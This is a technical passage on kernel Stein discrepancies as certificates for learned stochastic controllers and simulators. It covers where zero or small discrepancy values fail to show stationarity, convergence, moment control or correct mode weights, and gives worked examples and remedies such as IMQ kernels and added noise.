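Stationarity was only the first of the four claims a certificate might make. Lorch and colleagues point out that an SDE may have several stationary distributions. They avoid this problem by starting the model from μ, which is reasonable for fitting data, but operators may start a deployed system from a different distribution.

A process has at most one stationary distribution if its noise acts in every direction at every state and its drift and noise are Lipschitz. Under these conditions, a process that starts anywhere has a positive chance of being in any region of positive volume at any later time. If there were two different stationary distributions, we could construct from them two stationary distributions that occupy disjoint regions. But the process could pass from either region to the other, so neither could be stationary.

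The same property gives convergence from every starting state. The convergence theorem in Roberts and Rosenthal's survey excludes only a set of starting states with zero stationary probability. After any positive time, the noise has given the state a probability density, so the process is outside that set with probability one. Under the assumptions of the KDS theorem, a value of exactly zero therefore implies that the target is the only stationary distribution and that the system converges to it from every starting state, which is more than Lorch and colleagues claim. It does not establish how long convergence takes.

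Noise in every direction at every state is sufficient but not necessary for the stationary distribution to be unique. Lorch and colleagues cite Rafail Khasminskii's work on stochastic stability for uniqueness. His standard conditions require such noise only within some bounded region, and a finite average time to reach that region from outside. Systems with inertia often have noise in only some directions. In the underdamped Langevin diffusion, which Liu and colleagues include among their examples, random forces act on the velocity and affect the position only through it. The matrix σσᵀ is therefore singular, and the KDS theorem does not apply. The process still converges to a unique stationary distribution for well-behaved targets, because the randomness in the velocity spreads to the position.

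A KDS of zero can be misleading when the noise vanishes at some point. Suppose the drift and noise of a one-dimensional Lipschitz model are both zero at x = 0. A process that starts at 0 stays there, and a process that starts on one side never crosses to the other. If each side has its own stationary distribution, an equal mixture of the two has a KDS of zero, but a deployed system spends all its time on the side where it starts. Roberts and Rosenthal's three-state chain fails in the same way.

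### Systems without noise

Many learned policies are deterministic, and so are some of their training simulators. When both are deterministic, the generator reduces to Lf = b·∇f, and a discrepancy of zero can be very weak evidence about long-run behaviour.

The extreme case is a system that never moves. Its drift and noise are zero, so Lf is zero for every f and the KDS is zero for every target. In discrete time, one step leaves every distribution unchanged, so the MMD between μ and μK is zero. A controller that holds a robot in place would pass the test for any target.

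A system that does move can have several attractors. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has resting points at −1, 0 and 1. Runs that start to the right of 0 approach 1, and runs that start to the left approach −1. A target that puts probability one half on each of −1 and 1 has a KDS of zero, because the drift is zero at both points, yet no single run spends time near both. A target that puts all its probability on 0 also has a KDS of zero, but 0 is an unstable resting point, so even the slightest disturbance sends the system away for good. The test therefore cannot establish stability in the engineer's sense, which is that a system returns after a disturbance.

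With any noise coefficient σ > 0, however small, the same drift has a single stationary density, proportional to exp((x² − x⁴/2)/σ²). This density gives equal probability to the two sides, and the KDS is now positive for both of the targets above. If σ is small, however, a run may take an extremely long time to cross from one side to the other.

The problem can also arise without attractors. Let J again be the matrix that rotates a vector in the plane by 90 degrees. The system dx/dt = Jx moves every state around a circle at constant speed. Every distribution that is unchanged by rotation is stationary, including the standard normal target. But a run that starts one metre from the origin always stays at that distance, on a circle to which the target assigns zero probability.

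### Slowing a system down

The frozen system is also the limit of a sequence of slower and slower ones. Slowing a model shrinks its KDS, so any model, however wrong, belongs to a family whose KDS values approach zero. Every member of the family has the same incorrect stationary distribution, yet has noise in every direction and satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Only the frozen limit has a KDS of zero, and the theorem excludes it because it has no noise.

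Bleile and colleagues note that the SKDS has the same degeneracy, because it tends to zero as the parameters of their linear family do. They suggest fixing one parameter at a nonzero value and using knowledge of the application to choose its size and sign. In both papers, the linear models are trained with each variable's coefficient on itself fixed at −1.

This prevents the model from slowing down as a whole, but some combinations of variables can still move slowly. Take two variables with the drift matrix

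W = [ −1 0.999 ; 0.999 −1 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both diagonal entries are −1, as the rule requires. The difference between the variables decays at a rate of 1.999, but their sum decays at a rate of only 0.001. Suppose that the model has the correct covariance but its mean is wrong by 10 units in the slow direction. If the model starts from the target, its mean begins to move at 0.01 units per unit of time, so an error of 10 units appears in the test as an error of 0.01. An exact zero would still exclude the error, but a nearly zero value would not.

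### Reversibility and the SKDS

Bleile and colleagues prove a similar theorem, that the SKDS is zero if and only if the model is a reversible diffusion with μ as its stationary density. They assume that the target has a positive, continuously differentiable density on the whole space. The drift and σσᵀ must be bounded with bounded derivatives, and σσᵀ must be positive definite. The kernel and its derivatives up to second order in each argument must be bounded, and the RKHS must contain the smooth functions that vanish outside a bounded region.

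One further assumption is difficult to check. The circulation matrix c, which the tester usually cannot calculate, must also be bounded with bounded derivatives.

The proof that an SKDS of zero implies stationarity follows the earlier proof. If g is the gradient of a test function f, then Sg equals 2Lf, so an SKDS of zero makes the generator condition hold on the core. The additional conclusion comes from the vector fields that are not gradients, which detect any probability flux that remains in the stationary state. The SKDS can therefore be zero only if there is no such flux. Physicists call this condition detailed balance, and it is equivalent to reversibility.

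The rotating model of the previous section shows what this additional requirement costs. Let the drift be −θx + ωJx in the plane, with noise coefficient √2 and a standard normal target. The model's stationary distribution is normal with variance 1/θ in each coordinate, whatever the value of ω. It matches the target exactly when θ = 1. With a Gaussian kernel of length 1, the two discrepancies are

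KDS = 8(1 − θ)²/27

SKDS = 8[(1 − θ)² + ω²]/9

A model with θ = 1 and ω = ½ has the correct stationary distribution and an SKDS of 2/9. A model with θ = ½ and ω = 0 has the same SKDS, although its variance is twice what it should be. The KDS is zero for the first model and about 0.07 for the second. A zero SKDS implies that the target is stationary, but these examples show that a positive SKDS can occur either when the stationary distribution is wrong or when it is correct and the model has circulation.

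Training a model by minimising the SKDS would drive ω to zero along with the error in θ. This is harmless if only the stationary distribution matters and a reversible model can produce it. The second condition can fail when a single model has to fit several data sets. Bleile and colleagues train on observations of a system before and after various interventions, and they acknowledge that even a flexible family may contain no reversible model that fits every data set. It may then be impossible to reach an SKDS of zero on all of them, even if some non-reversible model has the right stationary distribution for each.

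### What a zero KSD establishes

In the sample-side test, a discrepancy of zero should mean that the distribution Q of the learned system's states equals the target μ. A discrepancy with this property separates μ from other distributions. Early proofs covered only restricted cases. Some required Q to have a differentiable log density, which excludes a robot that spends part of its time parked at exactly the same spot. Others required μ to have tails similar to a normal distribution's.

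The basic argument assumes that Q has a smooth density q. If the KSD is zero and the kernel is rich enough, the average of ∇·g + s·g under Q is zero for every suitable vector field g. Integration by parts then gives ∇q = sq. Since the score s is ∇p/p, the gradient of q/p is zero, so q/p is constant. Both densities integrate to one, so they are equal.

*Targeted Separation and Convergence with Kernel Discrepancies* (Barp, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to distributions without smooth densities. It proves that the discrepancy is positive for every Q that differs from the target and under which the score has a finite average size. The theorem requires a kernel that distinguishes finite measures and their derivatives, as the Gaussian, Matérn and other common kernels do. The vector fields in the kernel's RKHS must be bounded with bounded derivatives, and the Stein operator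 must map them to functions that average zero under the target.

The finite-average condition matters if the learned system makes extreme excursions. For example, a Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that its mean does not exist, so the score of a standard normal target, −x, has no finite average under it. A second theorem covers this case when Q has a density q, the kernel meets a square-integrability condition, and q times the difference between the scores of the target and Q is square-integrable.

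A third theorem covers every possible Q. It requires a standard kernel that depends only on x − y, and a target whose score is continuous and grows no faster than exp(C Σ√|xᵢ|) for some constant C. Any polynomial score satisfies the growth condition, but the score of a Gumbel target, which engineers use for extreme values such as yearly floods, grows exponentially on one side and so violates it. Barp and colleagues show that multiplying the kernel by a suitable weight can compensate for such growth.

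All three theorems assume that the target density is positive everywhere. If the target instead occupies two separate rooms, with zero density between them, a KSD of zero implies only that the ratio q/p is constant within each room. If the density also falls to zero at the walls, a system that spends 99 per cent of its time in the first room can have a KSD of zero, even if the target probability is split equally between the rooms.

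We cannot infer anything about the dynamics that produced Q from a zero KSD. If the frozen robot starts from states drawn from μ, its states keep that distribution and its KSD is zero, but its KSD is positive if its operators always start it at the charging station. The sample-side test therefore depends on how the rollouts begin, whereas the frozen robot's KDS is zero in either case. To support a claim about the long run, the tester has to know that Q is the long-run distribution from the starting states that matter.

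A tester also can never observe a KSD of exactly zero. A finite set of recorded states is a discrete distribution, so it differs from any target with a density. The first theorem of Barp and colleagues covers discrete distributions, so the KSD of every finite sample is strictly positive.

### Exact zeros in discrete time

Most of the difficulties with cores, unbounded drifts and explosion come from continuous time. In discrete time, the kernel discrepancy is the MMD between μ and μK. If the kernel is characteristic, an MMD of zero means that μK = μ, so μ is stationary. This result needs no assumptions about noise, smoothness or growth. It does not establish that μ is unique or that the system converges to it, as the frozen system shows.

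Comparing μ with the distribution after several steps weakens the conclusion. The deterministic cycle through states 1, 2 and 3 returns to its starting state after three steps, so a three-step test gives zero for every target, including one that puts all its probability on state 1. A zero after n steps shows only that μ is stationary for the process observed every n steps.

The step size also matters when a computer runs a learned diffusion. Lorch and colleagues simulate their models with the Euler–Maruyama method, which replaces the SDE with short steps of length h:

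x → x + b(x)h + σ(x)√h ξ

where ξ is a standard normal draw. The result is a different Markov process from the one in the KDS. For drift −x and noise √2, the diffusion has stationary variance 1, but the simulated process has variance 1/(1 − h/2). At h = 0.01, the step that Lorch and colleagues use, this is about 1.005.

A drift that grows faster than linearly can cause a much larger discrepancy. The diffusion from the previous section, with drift −x³/3 and noise √2, has a stationary distribution. In the simulated process, however, once |x| exceeds √(6/h), the drift overshoots zero so far that the next state tends to be further from zero than the last. For any step size, the process eventually diverges and has no stationary distribution. The threshold is about 24.5 at h = 0.01, which a run would practically never reach, but about 2.4 at h = 1, which a run would soon cross. For a controller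 that acts at fixed intervals, the relevant test is therefore the one for the discrete steps it actually takes.

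## Theorems about small values: kernels that miss distant mass

A tester never observes a discrepancy of exactly zero, so any certificate has to rely on small values. Even when the KSD is zero only at the target, a distribution with a small KSD may be far from the target.

Take a standard normal target in five dimensions and a Gaussian kernel of length 1. Suppose the learned system's states are spread evenly over a sphere of radius r around the origin, whereas a typical draw from the target lies about 2 units from it. The Stein kernel is

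k_μ(x, y) = (x·y + 5 − 2‖x − y‖²) exp(−‖x − y‖²/2)

Because of the exponential, pairs of points more than a few units apart contribute almost nothing. The sphere's surface has four dimensions, so the chance that two random points on it are within a few units of each other falls as 1/r⁴. Each close pair contributes about r², so KSD² falls as 1/r². With the constants worked out, the KSD is about 1.2/r, so a system that is always 100 units away has a KSD of 0.012. This is smaller than the KSD of 0.013 for a system whose distribution is right except for a mean that is off by 0.05.

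A discrepancy has convergence control if distributions converge weakly to the target whenever their discrepancies tend to zero. The spheres show that the Gaussian KSD lacks this property in five dimensions, even though it is positive for each of them. It fails because the probability escapes to infinity. A sequence of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, some ball contains at least 1 − ε of the probability of every distribution in the sequence. The spheres are not tight, because they eventually leave any ball.

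In the other direction, Gorham and Mackey prove that for common kernels the KSD tends to zero whenever the Wasserstein distance to the target does, provided the target's score is Lipschitz and has a finite average square.

### Why Gaussian and Matérn kernels fail

Gorham and Mackey show that, even with a standard normal target, the failure begins at dimension 3 for any kernel that decays fast enough, including the Gaussian and Matérn kernels. For each n, their counterexample consists of n points in a ball of radius 2n^(1/d) log n, with no two closer than 2 log n. They draw candidates uniformly from the ball and reject any that are too close to an accepted point. There is enough room because the ball's radius is n^(1/d) times the spacing.

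In the average over n² pairs that gives KSD², two different points contribute almost nothing, because the Gaussian factor is at most exp(−2(log n)²), which shrinks faster than any power of n. A point x paired with itself contributes ‖x‖² + d. There are only n such pairs, so their total contribution to the average is at most

4n^(2/d − 1)(log n)² + d/n

In three or more dimensions, the exponent 2/d − 1 is negative, so the bound tends to zero. Meanwhile the points spread out without limit, and the share of them inside any fixed ball also tends to zero.

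The number of points at which this matters depends on the dimension. In 20 dimensions, 1,000 such points have a KSD² of at most 0.40, which is the average value for 100 draws from the target. Most of the 1,000 points are about four times as far from the origin as a typical draw. In three dimensions, the upper bound on KSD² is still above 1 with a billion points.

Gorham and Mackey confirmed the failure numerically. They computed the KSD for these off-target point sets and for draws from the target, in several dimensions and with several kernels. With the Gaussian and Matérn kernels, the KSD of the off-target points fell towards zero, and it fell faster in higher dimensions.

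In one dimension, Gorham and Mackey prove that the common kernels do control convergence for a large class of targets. Their two theorems do not cover dimension 2, but probability can escape to infinity there too, though more slowly. One example is the density proportional to 1/(1 + ‖x‖²) out to radius R and zero beyond. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1 and a standard normal target, its KSD² is at most about 1/log R, while the share of probability in any fixed ball tends to zero as R grows.

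For the same class of targets, Gorham and Mackey prove that a sequence whose KSD tends to zero converges weakly to the target as long as the sequence is tight, meaning that no probability escapes to infinity. This holds for the Gaussian and Matérn kernels in every dimension. If walls and joint stops confine a robot to a known region, its distributions are tight. A learned simulator often has no such limits, so it can predict positions outside the building.

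### A kernel that decays slowly

Gorham and Mackey's remedy is the inverse multiquadric (IMQ) kernel:

k(x, y) = (c² + ‖x − y‖²)^β, with c > 0 and β < 0

They prove that the resulting KSD controls convergence in every dimension if β is between −1 and 0. In their experiments, they used c = 1 and β = −½, and the KSD of their off-target points stayed well above zero.

A rough scaling argument explains the range of β. For a normal target, the main term of the Stein kernel is x·y k(x, y). Moving every state s times further from the origin multiplies x·y by s² and the kernel by about s^(2β), so it multiplies the term by about s^(2 + 2β). The term therefore grows if β is above −1 and shrinks if it is below. On the five-dimensional sphere, with c = 1 and β = −½, the KSD is about 0.34√r, or 3.4 at r = 100. For β below −1, Gorham and Mackey prove that control fails in every dimension above 2β/(β +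 1). With β = −2, for example, it fails from dimension 5 upward.

The proof constructs a vector field g in the allowed class for which Tg(x) grows without limit as x moves away from the origin. The field points towards the origin, and its strength falls off slowly with distance. The average of Tg under the system's distribution cannot exceed the KSD, so Markov's inequality bounds the probability that Tg is very large, and therefore the probability that the system is far from the origin. With a fast-decaying kernel, the fields in the class fade too quickly for Tg to grow in this way.

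The theorem applies to targets that are distantly dissipative and have a Lipschitz score. A target is distantly dissipative if, for some κ > 0 and all states x and y that are far enough apart,

(s(x) − s(y))·(x − y) ≤ −κ‖x − y‖²

The condition is that when two copies of the Langevin diffusion are far apart, their drifts pull them together at a rate at least proportional to the distance between them. Mixtures of normal distributions with a common covariance satisfy it. Barp and colleagues extend the result to targets whose density falls off faster than exp(−‖x‖), and they do not require the score to be Lipschitz. In their theorem, the permitted range of β depends on the target's tails. If the density falls off like exp(−‖x‖^1.5), β must be strictly between −½ and 0, which excludes the usual choice of −½.

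Even where the theorem applies, it gives only a weak numerical guarantee. Gorham and Mackey bound the bounded-Lipschitz distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function whose maximum size and steepest slope add up to at most 1. This distance tends to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly. Their bound is a constant times 1/log(1/KSD), so halving it requires squaring the KSD, for instance from 0.01 to 0.0001. Even if the constant were 1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.05 would require a KSD of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In five dimensions, reaching that value would typically take more than 10¹⁸ exact draws from a standard normal target. The true distance may be much smaller than the bound, but a certificate can rely only on the proven bound.

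### Targets with heavy tails

Convergence control with the IMQ kernel depends on the score becoming large far from the origin. Gorham and Mackey prove that this control fails if the score is bounded and the kernel and its derivatives vanish at infinity, as they do for the IMQ kernel. In their counterexample, which works even in one dimension, n points lie on a line at distances n, 2n, …, n² from the origin.

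The logistic distribution illustrates the problem. Its density resembles a normal density but has exponential tails, and its score, −tanh(x/2), is always between −1 and 1. For n = 100, the points run from 100 to 10,000, where the target has practically no probability. With the usual IMQ kernel, their KSD² is 0.021, compared with an average of 0.013 for 100 draws from the target, so a tester could easily mistake one sample for the other.

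The problem is worse for targets with heavier tails, because their score tends to zero at large distances. For Student's t distribution, for example, Barp and colleagues prove that no bounded kernel gives convergence control. They suggest using a kernel that grows with distance to compensate for the shrinking score.

A second remedy changes the Stein operator. The diffusion Stein operator multiplies the vector field by a matrix m(x) before the other steps:

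T_m g = (1/p) ∇·(p m g)

If m is the identity matrix I, this is the Langevin operator. For a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom in d dimensions, one choice is m(x) = (1 + ‖x‖²/ν)I. The term that multiplies g is then −(ν + d − 2)x/ν, which grows in proportion to distance from the origin, as the score of a normal distribution does. The corresponding reference process has the same target as the Langevin process, but far from the origin it makes larger random moves and its drift pulls it back more strongly.

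### Rare states and moments

Weak convergence allows very long excursions if they are rare enough. The robot in the first section made such excursions, and its average distance from its station never shrank. An operator who cares about energy use or average error size also needs moments to converge. A moment of order q is the average of the qth power of a quantity such as distance.

*Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues, 2022) proves that standard KSDs, including those with Gaussian, Matérn and IMQ kernels, do not control moments of order above 1 if the target's score grows at most linearly. This is because adding a single point with weight w at distance r changes the KSD by only about wr but the second moment by wr². If w = 1/n and r = √n, the change in the KSD tends to zero as n grows, but the second moment still changes by 1.

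They tested this on a five-dimensional standard normal target. They added one point to n genuine draws, with every coordinate equal to √(n + 1), and gave it weight 1/(n + 1). As n grows, the resulting distribution converges weakly to the target, but the second moment of every coordinate tends to 2 instead of 1. The IMQ KSD still fell to zero. With 1,000 draws, the extra point adds at most 0.07 to the KSD, while genuine draws alone typically have a KSD of about 0.1.

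The IMQ kernel does not reliably control even the first moment when the distant states lie in many directions. Suppose a system in five dimensions follows the target except for a fraction 1/r of the time, when it is spread over the sphere of radius r. For large r, these excursions add about 1 to the system's average distance from the origin, but the IMQ discrepancy is about 0.34/√r, which tends to zero as r grows.

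Kanagawa and colleagues respond with a modified kernel, which they call IMQ⁺. For second moments and a normal target, it is

k(x, y) = √(1 + ‖x‖²) √(1 + ‖y‖²) / √(1 + ‖x − y‖²) + 1 + x·y

The last term adds linear vector fields to the class. The field g(x) = −x gives Tg(x) = ‖x‖² − d, which checks the second moment directly. In the five-dimensional experiment, the IMQ⁺ discrepancy stayed above zero for the off-target sequence and fell to zero for genuine draws. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that, for targets satisfying their dissipativity and growth conditions, discrepancies built this way tend to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly and their moments up to order q converge.

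They ran a similar experiment on a five-dimensional t distribution with six degrees of freedom. Each coordinate of the extra point was n + 1, which shifts the mean of every coordinate by 1 in the limit. The ordinary IMQ discrepancy again fell to zero. A diffusion operator with the matrix m given above, combined with an IMQ⁺ kernel, detected the error.

Kanagawa and colleagues also bound the error in moments by a power of the KSD, using a modified Matérn kernel. This is better than a logarithmic bound, but the exponent shrinks as the dimension grows. For second moments in five dimensions, the exponent is about 1/10 at best, so the KSD must fall about a thousandfold to halve the bound.

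Barp and colleagues modify the kernel in the opposite direction, reducing the influence of distant states. The resulting KSD tends to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly. An ordinary IMQ discrepancy can stay large despite weak convergence, because of one extremely distant point with very little weight. Liu and colleagues point out that the modified kernel requires a reasonable choice of origin, because it no longer depends only on the difference between two states. The modified KSD is also designed to ignore excursions that are rare enough, so it is a poor choice if those excursions are the danger.

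### Rollouts that occasionally run away

A learned simulator may produce realistic states almost all the time and occasionally diverge. Suppose its distribution is Q = (1 − ε)μ + εF, where F is the distribution of the runaway states. The Stein kernel averages to zero under μ, so

KSD(Q) = ε KSD(F)

The target is again the five-dimensional normal, but one state in 1,000 is 100 units from the origin. This raises the mean squared distance from 5 to 15. The table compares the KSD in this case with that in two others.

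| Distribution of the system's states | Gaussian kernel | IMQ kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Target with its mean shifted by 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| All states spread over the distant sphere | 0.012 | 3.4 |
| One state in 1,000 spread over the sphere | 0.00001 | 0.003 |
| One state in 1,000 at a single point on the sphere | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The IMQ kernel detects a system that has diverged completely. But if only one state in 1,000 is far away and those states lie in all directions, the IMQ KSD is about a ninth of its value for a trivial error in the mean. With IMQ⁺, the KSD is at least 4.4 in the last two rows. For a system that might diverge, the tester should use a kernel that controls the moments that matter, and choose it before seeing the results.

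The KSD with a Gaussian kernel is also risky as a training objective. On the five-dimensional sphere, it falls as the radius grows, so gradient descent that starts with distant states could push them further out.

No kernel can detect a runaway that the rollouts do not contain. If one rollout in 1,000 diverges, there is a 0.61 probability that a set of 500 contains no divergent rollout. The tester can also lose the evidence by discarding rollouts that end in numerical overflow. If divergent rollouts never return, the share of runaway states grows with rollout length. The system may then have no stationary distribution, and a low KSD from short rollouts would describe only a temporary phase.

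### Small values in the dynamics-side test

In the dynamics-side test, the samples cannot move far from the target, but the model's stationary distribution can still put most of its mass far away. The KDS can miss that mass because it is insensitive to the model's drift at states that are rare under the target. Suppose the target is N(0, 1) and the model is the Langevin diffusion with stationary distribution 0.01 N(0, 1) + 0.99 N(10, 1). At almost every state drawn from the target, the model's drift is extremely close to the correct value of −x. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, the KDS is less than 10⁻⁸, even though the model spends 99 per cent of its time around x = 10.

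As the second component moves further out, the KDS tends to zero and 99 per cent of the stationary probability escapes to infinity. Each of these models has a Lipschitz drift and constant noise, so a small KDS does not control convergence even among well-behaved diffusions. The IMQ kernel does not help, because the states where the drift is wrong almost never occur under the target.

If the model is reversible and meets further conditions, the SKDS can give a bound on the difference between μ and the model's stationary distribution π. Liu and colleagues describe the KDS as a squared diffusion KSD with π as the target and μ as the distribution under test. For a reversible model, the operator in the SKDS is exactly the diffusion Stein operator for π, with m = σσᵀ. The bound of Kanagawa and colleagues therefore applies to the SKDS, provided that the test uses their modified Matérn kernel and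 the model meets their conditions. It does not carry over directly to the KDS, which uses only gradient fields and so may be smaller.

To use this bound, the tester must show that the model's drift pulls it back from distant states and calculate a constant that depends on the model's mixing rate. For the model with components at 0 and 10, that constant is very large. Both steps require analysing the model over its whole state space, because the discrepancy computed on samples from μ determines neither the drift at distant states nor the constant.

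## Theorems and examples about small values: slow mixing and separated modes

Suppose a robot has two states, good and bad, and its designers accept 1 per cent of the time in the bad one. The learned chain switches from either state to the other with probability 0.0001 per step. If the chain starts from the target, the probability of the bad state after one step is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 − 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.010098

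The change over one step, called the residual, is 0.000098. But the robot is equally likely to switch in either direction, so in the long run it spends 50 per cent of its time in the bad state.

The kernels that miss distant mass do so because their test functions fade with distance. This example has no distant states, and a better kernel would not help, because the first step changes the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 by at most 0.000098.

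### From the residual to the long-run error

Let a be the probability of switching from good to bad, b the probability of switching back, and m the target probability of the bad state. In the long run the chain spends a share a/(a + b) of its time in the bad state. The residual is

r = (1 − m)a − mb = a − m(a + b)

Dividing by a + b gives

r/(a + b) = a/(a + b) − m

The long-run error, on the right-hand side, therefore equals the residual divided by the sum of the switching probabilities. For the robot, this is 0.000098/0.0002 = 0.49. In Roberts and Rosenthal's two-state chain, tested against an even split, the residual is 0.15 and the switching probabilities add up to 1.1, so the error is 0.136. The robot's error is more than three times larger even though its residual is about 1,500 times smaller.

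The identity also follows from adding up the changes over time. At each step, the change in the probability of the bad state is 1 − a − b times the previous change. For the robot this factor is 0.9998, so the small changes continue in the same direction for thousands of steps.

Larger chains have a similar bound. The distance between two distributions here is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If every step multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most ρ < 1, the long-run error is at most the residual divided by 1 − ρ. A certificate based on a small residual therefore needs a proven value of ρ, or some other bound on the mixing rate.

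Even without such a bound, a small residual limits the error over a short deployment. Applying the same Markov chain to two distributions never increases this distance between them, so if a system starts from the target, its distance from the target after n steps is at most n times the residual. For the robot, the bound after 100 steps is 0.0098 and the true error is 0.0097. After 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.98, which is nearly useless, and the robot is in the bad state with probability 0.43.

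The sample-side test also has trouble with this chain. A rollout of 1,000 steps that starts in the good state has a 90 per cent chance of never leaving it. Systems that move freely within one region but rarely switch to another, as this one does, are called metastable.

### The continuous bound

For diffusions, an integral over time replaces the sum over steps. Liu and colleagues present a theorem that Jackson Gorham and co-authors first proved in *Measuring Sample Quality with Diffusions* (2016). The theorem uses a Wasserstein decay rate, which is a decreasing function r such that, for every x and y, two copies of the diffusion started at x and y have distributions at time t that are at most r(t)‖x − y‖ apart in Wasserstein distance. The integral of r over all future time, s_r, is small when the effect of the starting state fades quickly.

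Let Q be the distribution of the samples and P the stationary distribution of the diffusion that supplies the Stein operator. Suppose that its noise matrix σσᵀ and circulation matrix c are constant. If S is the Stein discrepancy, then

W(Q, P) ≤ 3s_r max{ S, [√2 S (E‖G‖)² (2M + 1/s_r)²]^(1/3) }

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, M is the Lipschitz constant of the drift, and G is a standard normal vector with the same dimension as the state.

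The main step of the proof resembles the sum over steps. For a function h whose slope never exceeds 1, the proof starts the diffusion at x and integrates over time the difference between the expected value of h and its long-run average. The result, u(x), has slope at most s_r and satisfies −Lu = h − E_P[h]. Averaging both sides over Q shows that the error in the average of h equals a Stein average for a test function whose slope is at most s_r. The cube root arises because the theorem's test functions must also have bounded higher derivatives, so the proof smooths h slightly, which adds another error.

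With a standard normal target, Liu and colleagues' convention gives the drift −x/2 and noise coefficient 1. Two copies driven by the same noise approach each other at the rate r(t) = exp(−t/2), so s_r = 2 and M = ½. The bound becomes

W ≤ 6 max{ S, [2.25√2 S (E‖G‖)²]^(1/3) }

A guaranteed distance of 0.1 requires the cube root to be at most 1/60. In one dimension, (E‖G‖)² = 2/π, so S must be at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. In 100 dimensions, (E‖G‖)² is about 99.5, so S must be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Halving the guaranteed distance requires dividing S by eight.

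These requirements are much stricter than necessary for the normal target. If the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 0.1, both the discrepancy and the true distance are 0.1, but the theorem guarantees only that the distance is below 3.5. Older results in Stein's method give W ≤ 2S for this one-dimensional target, so a discrepancy of 0.05 would guarantee a distance of at most 0.1. Liu and colleagues give a nearly linear bound for smoother drift and noise, but its constant is not explicit.

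The theorem covers classical Stein discrepancies, not kernel ones. The classical class contains every vector field g whose size, derivative, and derivative's Lipschitz constant are all at most 1. The unit ball of a smooth kernel such as the Gaussian fits inside this class after rescaling, so a small classical discrepancy implies a small kernel discrepancy. A certificate needs the converse, that a small kernel discrepancy implies a small classical one.

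According to Liu and colleagues, no efficient way to compute the classical discrepancy is known beyond one dimension. A graph Stein discrepancy avoids this problem by imposing the smoothness limits only at sample points and between selected pairs of them. It is never smaller than the classical discrepancy, so a tester can use its value in the bound instead. Computing it in d dimensions requires solving d linear programs.

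### Whose mixing rate matters

In the sample-side test, s_r belongs to the reference process for the target. Designers who choose a simple target can bound its mixing rate without knowing anything about the learned system. But the bound applies only to the states in the rollouts, which may be too short to show the system's long-run behaviour.

In the dynamics-side test, P is the learned system's own stationary distribution, so s_r measures how quickly the effect of the system's starting state fades. The bound accounts for the slow models that make the KDS misleading, because slowing a diffusion by a factor of 100 divides S by 100 but multiplies s_r by 100, so the bound stays the same. However, as with the SKDS bound, the tester cannot get the mixing rate from reference states alone and needs a separate proof of mixing. Such proofs exist for some controllers.

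### Separated modes

When deep valleys separate a distribution's modes (the peaks of its density), a score-based test can check the shape of each peak but barely detect how much probability it holds. Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, illustrate this with an example from Li Wenliang and Heishiro Kanagawa. The example compares two mixtures of the same normal distributions, which have variance 1 and are centred at −5 and 5. One mixture weights them 0.2 and 0.8, and the other reverses the weights.

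Near −5, almost all the density comes from the left-hand component. Its weight only multiplies the density by a constant, which does not affect the score. The two scores therefore agree around both peaks and differ only near 0, where there is hardly any probability. Zhang and colleagues measure the difference with the Fisher divergence, half the average squared difference between the scores. Here it is about 10⁻⁵, although matching the distributions would require moving 60 per cent of the probability a distance of 10.

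The KSD has the same weakness. Suppose the target's two modes have weights 0.2 and 0.8, and the learned system's states have these weights reversed. With a Gaussian kernel of length 1, the KSD is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the IMQ kernel gives almost the same value. A sample drawn exactly from the target would need about 50 billion states before its KSD typically fell that low.

The two-state identity explains the size of the signal. If the Langevin diffusion for this target starts with the wrong weights on the modes, it takes about 90,000 units of time to remove most of the error, and an error of 0.6 divided by 90,000 is about 7 × 10⁻⁶. With s_r this large, the theorem above would require a classical discrepancy of about 10⁻²³ to guarantee a Wasserstein distance of 0.1.

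Gorham and Mackey tested closer modes and found no such problem. Their target was an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −1.5 and 1.5. They compared draws from the whole mixture with draws from one component. In one dimension, the IMQ KSD of the mixture sample fell roughly as 1/√n, while that of the one-component sample stayed well above zero. The table extends their example to wider gaps, using exact distributions rather than samples.

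| Centres of the two modes | Wasserstein distance when one mode is missing | IMQ KSD when one mode is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ±1.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| ±3 | 3 | 0.012 |
| ±5 | 5 | 0.000004 |

As the modes move apart, the true error grows and the KSD falls almost to zero. This is consistent with Gorham and Mackey's theorem on convergence control, which covers normal mixtures with a common covariance. For any fixed gap between the modes, a sequence whose KSD tends to zero still converges to the target, but with modes at ±5 the KSD has to be far below 0.000004 before it gives any information about the weights.

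The problem also occurs with discrete states. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) reports an experiment with mixtures of two Poisson distributions, using a version of the Fisher divergence for discrete data. The divergence identified the correct mixing proportion when the components overlapped, but it was nearly constant across proportions when they were well separated.

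If reference states from the target are available, counting the states near each peak reveals the difference between 20 and 80 per cent with a few dozen samples. The ordinary MMD between the rollouts and the reference states also detects this difference, with a value of about 0.64 under the same Gaussian kernel. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities* (2019), Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues suggest a similar workaround for fitting densities, in which one clusters the data, fits a model to each cluster and weights the models by the number of samples. They warn that clustering may be difficult in many dimensions, when samples are sparse but the clusters are not fully separate.

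### Adding noise

As another remedy, Zhang and colleagues add probability between the modes by mixing both distributions with a broad density before comparing them. In the example with modes at ±5, they give half the weight to a normal density with mean 0 and variance 9. The scores then differ where there is substantial probability, and the Fisher divergence is smallest at the correct weight. When they trained neural density models on two targets with isolated parts, their method reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, from 3.52 to 0.17 on one target and from 0.22 to 0.01 on the other.

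The drawback of mixing the target with m is that the mixture's score depends on the target's normalising constant, which score-based tests normally avoid. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in training by fitting a model to the mixed data and then subtracting m.

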